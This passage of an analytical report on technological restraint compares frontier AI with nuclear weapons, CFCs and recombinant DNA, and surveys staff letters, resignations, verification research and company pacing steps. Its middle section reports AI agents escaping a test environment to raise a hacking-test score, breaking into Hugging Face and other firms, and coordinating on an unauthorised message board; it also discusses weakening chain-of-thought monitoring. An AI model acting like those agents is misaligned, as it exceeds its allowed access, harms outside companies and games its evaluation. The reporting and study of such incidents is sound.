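The campaign may have influenced Reagan's decisions to take a softer line towards Moscow from early 1984 and, in 1987, to sign a treaty with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, abolishing a whole class of missiles. Gorbachev's rise, Soviet economic trouble and Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons could also explain this shift.

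Reagan's objection resembles one lesson from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. A freeze on frontier AI would face this problem as long as one country was ahead.

### Chemicals that destroy ozone

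In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet radiation. Many American shoppers stopped buying CFC sprays. One large manufacturer, S. C. Johnson, stopped using the gases in 1975, and the United States banned most such sprays in 1978. Replacing CFCs in sprays was fairly easy because cheap alternatives existed, but replacing them in refrigerators and industrial solvents was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, fought further limits and cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely.

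British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont said that it could supply substitutes for ozone-depleting CFCs in about five years if regulation created a market. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production, and DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making the gases. Governments later tightened the treaty to require a full phase-out. The treaty has lasted because members restrict trade with outsiders and richer countries help poorer ones with the cost. Every country has now joined.

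DuPont's motives were mixed. It could hope to profit from costlier substitutes that smaller rivals would struggle to make, and CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its sales. The substitutes made a strict treaty affordable, but DuPont developed most of them because it expected regulation.

An AI equivalent would be a product that earned most of the same money but couldn't automate AI research. A cap on research compute works partly this way, because it lets companies keep selling today's models.

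### How frontier AI compares

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Producers | Visible harm | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, 1939–40 | Speculative | Very high | A few laboratories | None yet | Hard |
| Recombinant DNA | Low, then high | Some | Few laboratories, then many | None | Hard, but funders had influence |
| Heritable gene editing | Low so far | Little | Many potential clinics | Little so far | Hard before a birth |
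| Nuclear power | High | Indirect | Few suppliers | High after accidents | Easy |
| Modified crops | High | None | A few seed companies | Feared more than seen | Fairly easy |
| Nuclear weapons, 1980s | Low | Very high | Two main powers | Very high | Launchers easier than warheads |
| CFCs | Moderate | Little | A few chemical companies | High after 1985 | Fairly easy |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | A few leaders, others close behind | Some incidents; catastrophe only predicted | Data centres easier than algorithms |

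AI's commercial value makes restraint much harder. DuPont could stop making CFCs and stay in business, whereas frontier models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, utilities and seed companies also had a lot to lose, and campaigners beat them in some countries. Military value looks like the harder obstacle. Neither scientists' secrecy about fission nor the nuclear freeze movement stopped the US from building the nuclear weapons its government wanted. Google's staff got the company to give up a Pentagon AI contract in 2018, but other companies could still sell to the Pentagon.

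The best counterexample is the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the treaty, which states negotiated, with the Asilomar meeting, which individual scientists organised. By 1975 the United States had given up its biological weapons, which its leaders considered of limited use. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its own programme. An AI agreement with checks that weak could leave countries that comply worse off.

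AI's position is most mixed on verification. Large data centres are as hard to hide as power stations, and *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes moving AI chips into monitored sites. But a few people could keep a better algorithm secret, as they could with Fermi's carbon measurement. Detection also has to come early enough for others to respond. In the 2010s scientists noticed from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again, traced much of it to eastern China and saw emissions fall after 2018. That was early enough because the ozone layer could tolerate a few years of cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an AI agreement lasts only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

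The small number of leading AI developers helps, because a regulator has few companies to watch. But even in a small group, one holdout can be enough to ruin a plan, as Joliot's refusal ruined the secrecy plan. Visible harm helped to renew opposition to nuclear power and came shortly before the ozone treaty. AI has had accidents, including agents that broke into other companies' systems, but an intelligence explosion might do no visible harm until it was too late to stop. Berg's letter is encouraging because biologists paused in response to a prediction, though they gave up very little by doing so.

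There are too few cases to tell which feature matters most. For example, nuclear weapons had great military value and limits on them were hard to verify, so we can't tell from the freeze which of the two mattered more.

### Cases that never make the list

People who study restraint tend to collect examples of it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* deliberately looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for others. Such examples can show that restraint happens and suggest what helps it, but they can't show how often it succeeds, because a list of ten successes would look the same whether people had tried twenty times or a thousand.

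The failures include some of the closest parallels to AI. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which they thought could become a weapon of genocide. President Truman ordered the work to continue three months later. The Americans tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union soon followed. The scientists had expertise, official positions and a moral argument, but they barely delayed the bomb.

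Other technologies stalled for reasons that had little to do with caution. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Campaigners had objected to the noise of supersonic airliners, but Concorde also burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet, and oil prices soared just before it entered service. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928 and nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing huge numbers of people. Grace takes this as a sign that economic pressure is weaker than people think. It also shows that a technology can stall for a decade without opposition, so a campaigner who had opposed penicillin in those years might have wrongly claimed credit for the delay.

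Estimates of a technology's value can also overstate the incentive to build it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most of that value would be spread across the world, and no company could collect it. The income from frontier AI goes to the companies that build it, which gives them a much stronger reason to continue.

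A fairer test would start with every serious attempt to restrain a technology, choose the cases before looking at the results, and compare similar places that made different choices. Austria and France come close to such a comparison for nuclear power. Similar comparisons are much harder to find for frontier AI because a few companies develop it for a world market.

### Technologies that improve themselves

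None of these technologies automated the research behind it, though some helped their own development in weaker ways. Reactors produce plutonium, which can fuel other reactors, and recombinant DNA gave biologists tools for making better tools. But people still had to design and run the experiments, so the speed of their work limited progress.

Restraint could therefore come late and still help. About 16 months passed between Szilard's first letter to Joliot and Breit's censorship plan. American officials took two years to turn Berg's letter into formal guidelines, and the ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning. In the worked example of an intelligence explosion with r at 1.5, the runaway point comes only about 19 months after the pace of progress has doubled. On that timeline, Breit's plan would have come just in time, but the DNA guidelines and the ozone treaty would have come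 too late. Weart concludes from the fission story that late may be far better than never, but that is much less true of an accelerating technology.

A single breach also matters more in AI than in gene editing, because a secret AI project could use its results to speed itself up. He Jiankui's experiment did not make the next one faster. The danger depends on the project's size. In the worked example, a project that started with the same software and a tenth of the research effort would take nearly 18 years to reach the runaway point, instead of just over three. A limit that a small project evaded could therefore still cause a long delay, as long as nobody gave that project more chips or better methods.

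The historical cases are a better guide while people still do much of the research, because people did the research in those cases too. Rules that kept AI out of AI research would preserve that similarity for as long as they held. If AI takes over the research before such rules take effect, anyone trying to slow it will have no precedent.

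## What AI researchers have done to slow the field

People still set the priorities in AI research and judge the results, so researchers could slow the field by refusing to do that work. They can also find evidence that persuades others to slow down, and build the tools needed for an agreement to do so. So far few researchers have refused, and the evidence researchers have produced has had more visible effects than the refusals.

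### The staff letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). An early version of the letter's page lists 1,171, and Simon Willison later reported 1,324 on his weblog.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They said that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

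They did not ask any company to slow down immediately or propose a limit or a date, and none of them promised to stop working if the government did nothing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

The employees' letter calling for a slowdown is poor evidence on whether staff can slow a company whose managers want to go faster, because leaders at several of the companies supported it. Amodei signed, as did Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and according to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to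 comment.

According to figures Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the letter's signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, or about 4 per cent of the three together. These percentages are based on LinkedIn's staff counts, which presumably include sales and office staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

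John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the start-up Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge is something everyone knows and knows that the others know. An engineer who privately wants a slowdown risks less by speaking up once a thousand colleagues and the chief scientist have signed the same request.

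Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thought the wording was too soft. "Emerging risks", for instance, could mean that summer's break-ins or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the vagueness was deliberate but thought it was worth accepting to get so many important signatures.

The letter clearly changed the vocabulary. Amodei borrowed its phrase "pacing the frontier" for his September essay and linked to the letter. Its effect on the speed of the work is harder to find. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training partly in response to the staff's concerns. But according to Axios, Altman attributed OpenAI's pause to its agents' break-in, and the pause began before a podcast interview that came out on the same day as the letter, so the letter can't have caused it.

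### Resignations

Researchers have also left frontier companies in protest, mostly one at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He risked losing shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that requirement after journalists reported it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

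Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, who had led the same team, founded a company to build superintelligence safely. Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines. These moves may have made AI safer, but all three researchers kept working in the field.

Tech Brew (2026) reported that at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026. Their reasons were quite different. Zoë Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He planned to leave the field to study poetry, but because he had been working on safety, his departure removed protective work and did not slow capabilities research.

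Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was different because he had worked on pretraining for three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he urged other AI researchers to think twice about their work. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026).

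Earlier warnings like Coxon's had gone largely unnoticed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that Coxon's resignation drew more attention mainly because of its timing. The public had just seen OpenAI's agents attack another company and its models solve a famous problem in mathematics, so more people outside the industry were ready to worry. On this account, the same resignation would have drawn little attention a year earlier. Others who resign to raise the alarm therefore can't count on the same response.

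*为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司* (2026), a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经, summarises *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of AI, some opposed military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Most had known about the dangers when they joined, but had lost trust in their employers' leaders. Former staff have since founded an independent auditing organisation, AVERI, so a resignation can add to outside scrutiny even when the company fills the vacancy.

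### Project Maven

Google's staff successfully protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When employees learned that Google was supplying the software, about 4,000 signed a letter of protest and roughly a dozen resigned. In June 2018, about two months after the letter became public, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

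Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a company that builds data software for governments, took over much of the work, and other contractors joined in. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

So the work did move elsewhere, and any delay was too short to stop the military from using the system. The Pentagon still had the money and wanted the product, and many companies knew how to recognise objects in images. Giving way also cost Google little, since its managers had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million.

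Far fewer people know how to train the best AI models than could label drone footage in 2018, so a company would struggle to replace a whole team that refused to work. But OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier models and would resist a refusal much harder than Google did. Staff at every leading company would also have to refuse, or the work could move to another company, as Maven did. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* come from rival companies, but they have only asked for tools.

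### The arithmetic of withdrawal

The growth equation gives a rough estimate of what a refusal across the whole field would achieve. Progress depends on research effort raised to the power λ, so if a share w of that effort disappears, every step takes longer by the factor:

(1 − w)^(−λ)

With λ at 0.75 and w at 10 per cent, this is 0.9^(−0.75), or about 1.08. The timetable lengthens by 8 per cent, so a milestone that was a year away arrives about a month late.

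| What happens | Effort lost | Delay to a milestone a year away |
|---|---|---|
| People who supply a tenth of all effort leave the field | 10% | About a month |
| New staff make up half the loss | 5% | About two weeks |
| A tenth of the people leave, but AI supplies 80 per cent of the effort | 2% | Less than a week |
| Everyone who leaves joins another frontier company | About 0% | None |

"Effort" here means contribution, which can differ greatly from headcount. If the 4 per cent of staff who signed the letter made average contributions and all left for good, the delay would be about 11 days. If they supplied a fifth of the effort, because so many are senior scientists, the delay would be more than two months.

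These figures treat research effort as labour alone, which overstates the delay when people leave. Experiments also need compute, which stays behind. If labour and compute have equal weight, losing a tenth of the labour lengthens the timetable by only 4 per cent.

The third row assumes that AI can do whatever the missing people did, which is doubtful today. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its code, but people still chose the experiments and caught the mistakes. If only a few hundred people can do that well, losing some of them could slow research by far more than their share of the hours worked. Researchers have the most power while their judgement is scarce, and they will lose it as AI learns to choose experiments too. A strike planned for when AI research becomes fully automatic would come too late to have much effect.

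Withdrawal also leaves the returns to research, r, unchanged. If r is above 1, withdrawal delays the explosion but doesn't change its course once it starts. Withdrawal could prevent the explosion only if enough people refused for long enough that nobody could finish automating AI research.

### What the Hugging Face investigation changed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

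They found that the attack was much larger than OpenAI had first described. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over six days, when people had previously believed it was one or two. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

The investigation soon became part of the case for pacing. To judge how much it contributed, it helps to put the events in order:

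| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| 28 July | Staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| 4 September | State lawmakers call for an agreed framework for pacing |
| September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the date of the reports. They came out four weeks after the staff letter, so METR's findings did not prompt the letter. The disclosure of the incident could have persuaded some staff to sign, but the letter was probably in preparation before 21 July, because staff at several companies had to agree on the text. Anthropic's call for a way to pause certainly came earlier.

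METR's findings more plausibly led to the events of September. Nine days after the report, lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California asked frontier companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate themselves and outsiders would verify. According to a California State Senate press release, the lawmakers described the agents' behaviour as "a warning shot to us all". In their letter, they said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

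The incident was one of two reasons Amodei gave for changing his mind about speed. Linking to METR's report, he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. One or two misbehaving agents would not have supported that argument, so the investigators' work seems to have mattered here. His other reason was the faster progress since the summer, which he would have known about without METR. In the same month, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

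Three people spent six days on this investigation, less effort than a company puts into many routine experiments. They could do it only because OpenAI gave them access. In late July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR had proposed a regular process, described by The Decoder, in which companies would log such incidents and outsiders would look for the causes of the most serious ones. By then METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies.

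### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators depend on insiders who will talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

OpenAI found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust, denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no public details. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

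The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each has a separate story:

- Korbak reported that OpenAI had told him, verbally only, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he replied.
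- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, by the letter's account, told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was negotiating commitments between companies to keep AI systems open to monitoring. He removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and believed that senior people supported the work.

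Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to protect secrets and keep personnel matters private, and the three have an interest in their own version. But the uncertainty may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators if they don't know which conversations could get them fired.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR. They urged the company to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, employees may not talk to the evaluators as freely as Korbak did.

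One researcher can contribute a lot without withholding any work, as Wang did. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, she coined the term "pacing", and 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition that made it popular.

### Research on verification

In their letter, staff asked for tools that mostly do not exist yet. These tools matter because restraint depends on trust. Given the payoffs in the stag hunt described earlier, side A expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that side B is also holding back is above one third.

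Suppose A puts that chance at 25 per cent, so A races. Researchers then invent an inspection that an honest developer passes 95 per cent of the time and a cheat passes 20 per cent of the time. If B passes, A should raise its estimate to about 61 per cent, and holding back becomes the better choice. The inspection changes A's choice by giving A better information, without changing B's intentions or the danger of AI.

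False alarms also matter, because each one could end the agreement. If A inspects B every two weeks and an honest B fails 5 per cent of inspections, B will fail more than once a year on average. Researchers therefore have to make inspections more accurate or find a second test to settle suspicious results.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would record the data and program it used. An inspector could then rerun a small part of the training to see whether the recorded data and program turn one snapshot into the next. Regulators would also have to track who owns the chips, because the method cannot check unregistered ones.

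No such inspection can find a better algorithm in a researcher's notebook. People placed inside a company, such as the evaluators that Amodei calls essential for verifying any commitment to pace, may notice work that chip inspections would miss. Some agreements would also depend on monitoring the models themselves. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader can sometimes spot a harmful plan in that text. Designs that reason without text would remove this check. Korbak and colleagues report that the check is already getting weaker, and they want companies to agree not to weaken it further.

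Verification research removes one of the main reasons executives and governments give for not slowing AI, but they may still refuse to slow it. Even so, for a small number of researchers, this work could be a better use of time than quitting. By the earlier arithmetic, if a hundred average staff quit companies employing 26,000, they would delay a milestone a year away by about a day.

### Safety research that improves products

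Some safety research speeds AI up. The standard example is learning from human feedback, which a team at OpenAI and DeepMind presented in 2017 as a way to teach a machine goals that are hard to write down. Paul Christiano led the work, and Leike and Amodei were among the co-authors.

A person looks at two examples of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each example a score R so that the scores predict the person's choices:

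chance that the person prefers A to B = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the predicted chance is about 73 per cent. The machine then practises to get higher scores. The researchers used about 900 such comparisons, which took people less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement nobody had written a formula for.

The same method turned out to make language models much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the method, and its success drew money and rivals into the field.

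People disagree about how much this sped up AI progress. Christiano argued in 2023 that the effect was small, because companies had strong reasons to make their models useful and would have found some way to do it. This is plausible, since training a model on good example answers helps a great deal. But the timing of ChatGPT may have mattered even if something like it was bound to come.

Safety research can be worthwhile even when it has a side effect of this kind. Suppose that each year of safety work halves the risk of disaster, one of the rates used earlier. A method that brings dangerous AI forward by a month then raises the risk by about 6 per cent of its former level, so it is worth having if it also reduces the risk by more than that. If safety work achieves less each year, losing a month adds less risk, and a smaller reduction is enough to justify the method. But researchers can't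 measure either effect in advance, and the commercial one usually shows up first.

### Speeding up safety research instead

Some researchers would rather speed up safety research than slow down capabilities research. Faster safety research could shorten the delay needed, and AI might do much of that research.

Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who used to think slowing down was pointless but was shocked by how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers the commentator knew. If safety work moves that fast, six extra months might determine the outcome. But this is one person's impression, and METR's trial with programmers showed how wrong such impressions can be.

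In the test by Kirgis and colleagues described earlier, agents did all the engineering for two research projects, but the experts rejected the results. If safety research is similar, people would still have to define the problems and check the answers, but could leave much of the rest to AI.

AI might make safety research several times faster, but safety researchers will get more done in the time they have only if it speeds up their work more than it speeds up capabilities research. If AI makes both twice as fast, safety researchers have half the time and get the same amount done. If it makes capabilities research three times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, they get a third less done than they would have without AI.

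Capabilities research may well gain more from AI's help than safety research does. An agent can see at once from benchmarks and loss curves whether a capabilities idea worked, but some of the most important questions in safety, such as whether a model will still behave well once it can escape supervision, have no such score. Companies could correct for this by giving AI's help to safety teams first, or by accepting a cap that covers only capabilities research. An auditor would then have to tell the two kinds of research apart. In 2017, even the researchers who invented learning from human feedback might have found it difficult to say which kind they were doing.

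## What founders, investors and companies have done

Some researchers who lost trust in their employer's approach to safety founded their own companies, hoping to build AI more carefully. Founders and executives can also hold back their own company's work, and investors can choose what to fund.

### The race to the top

Anthropic is the main test of whether a careful company can make a whole industry more careful. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. In his November essay, Amodei explains how Anthropic is supposed to reduce the risk from everyone's AI:

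1. Many groups can build powerful AI, so the danger depends heavily on how they build it.
2. A careful company can invent ways to control AI and publish them, and rivals can then adopt them.
3. Good practices attract staff and customers, which gives rivals a reason to copy them.
4. The company's published analyses of risk help the public to oversee the whole industry.
5. Together these effects make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

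Amodei's evidence for the third step comes from recruitment. When candidates join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but objects that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise what it values, so rivals may get a false idea of what matters to recruits.

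The fifth step is the least certain, because it leaves out any speed-up the company causes. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds that it still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz uses this to argue that if Anthropic could set an example from second place, it doesn't need to lead, and that by leading it draws rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top.

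A new competitor faces a trade-off similar to that of safety research that also improves products. If each year of safety work halves the risk of disaster, a competitor that brings dangerous AI forward by three months has to cut the whole industry's risk by about 16 per cent to make up for the lost time.

### A chain of competitors

OpenAI entered the race for the sake of safety before Anthropic did. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. When ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried out a rival product. By then the founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever founded his own company a year later.

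Critics see a pattern in which each founder distrusts the existing companies and starts another. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says the company heads' excuse is that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares does not claim to know whether that could ever justify building superintelligence, but he argues that anyone who attempts it has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

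On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced an open letter against the company in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, claims that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff. The letter has more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They don't all want AI to slow down. They include the founders of the campaign group PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for arguing that AI should go faster.

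A new company speeds up the field only if it brings in people, money or ideas that would not otherwise have gone into frontier AI. Anthropic's founders already worked at OpenAI, and separate companies waste effort by repeating one another's experiments. But Anthropic has since grown to more than 5,000 employees and raised large sums, and many of those people and much of that money might otherwise have gone to work outside frontier AI.

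### Evidence for each account

If the race to the top is the stronger effect, rivals are likely to adopt costly safety practices soon after Anthropic does, even without pressure from a law or scandal. If competition is the stronger effect, they are likely instead to spend more and release models sooner whenever Anthropic gains ground.

Some of the record fits the first account. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked the leading companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's rivals may not have been copying it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critic who considers the strategy deeply flawed still thinks Anthropic has probably improved some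 competitors' safety practices.

Other events fit the second account. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic held back a working version of its chatbot, Claude, partly to avoid starting a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Some of Anthropic's early supporters had understood that it would not push the frontier forward, but several of its models have led the field since 2024. In February 2026, the company dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

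Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it loses a lot by doing so, but he finds other decisions deeply disappointing.

The best evidence would be meeting records from rival companies, which could show whether managers added a safeguard, or brought forward a launch, because of something Anthropic did. Such records seldom become public, although Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed Altman's email about Google. So far, rivals have most clearly imitated Anthropic by writing policies and giving outsiders access, which does little to slow them down. Amodei's own admission supports the claim that leading the field speeds it up, so the race-to-the-top argument is harder to prove.

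### Anthropic's steps in autumn 2026

Amodei's September and November essays turned pacing into company policy, though mostly in the form of small first steps.

| Step | What it restricts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | All research |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The first training stage of the next model | Smaller experiments |
| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | The same research with older models |
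| Paused general release | Public access to new frontier models | Use inside the company |
| Transfer of technical staff to safety and security | Labour for capabilities research | The work of everyone else |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In the September essay, Amodei proposes that they check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October Anthropic gave such access to six METR staff. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also names SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture.

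Evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, but they could make a promise to slow down believable. How believable it is depends on what they can see and publish. Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the assessment that found the company's pace had doubled. METR also found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might have read it differently.

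The pretraining delay moves the start of the next model's training from November to January, or later if Anthropic is still unsatisfied. The company plans to use the time to find and fix weaknesses in its software, set up highly restricted computing clusters and remove bad examples from its training data, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Amodei expects the smaller experiments to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay", while in Lifland's simulation they make up for nearly all of it. The two estimates may refer to different delays, since Anthropic's next model could arrive weeks late while the date of dangerous capabilities barely moves.

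Some readers doubted that the pause was real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic may just have finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. A reply said that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. The evaluators could settle this if Anthropic let them publish how it used its chips before and during the delay.

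Moving staff to safety work may slow Anthropic more than delaying its next model's release does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company transferred dozens of technical employees in recent months and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A hundred people are about 2 per cent of the company, but these come from the teams that build the models. If they supplied a tenth of the research effort, then by the earlier formula for withdrawal, moving them would delay Anthropic itself by about a month in reaching a milestone a year away. Unlike people who resign, they would also spend their time on safety.

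Anthropic paused general release because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. The pause protects the public from misuse but does not slow research. It could speed research up by freeing chips that would have served customers, though it also stops rivals from training on the new model's answers. Limits on internal use do more to slow research, and Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

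### OpenAI's answer

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI. OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than "private companies acting alone", as The Inquirer (2026) reported. By November Altman and Brockman were calling for developers to agree on shared limits, with Pachocki's perplexity measure as a possible yardstick. Such limits would not restrict OpenAI until other companies accepted them.

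Competition law may prevent companies from making such an agreement. It generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting what they produce, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A company can lawfully slow down alone, but it risks falling behind its rivals.

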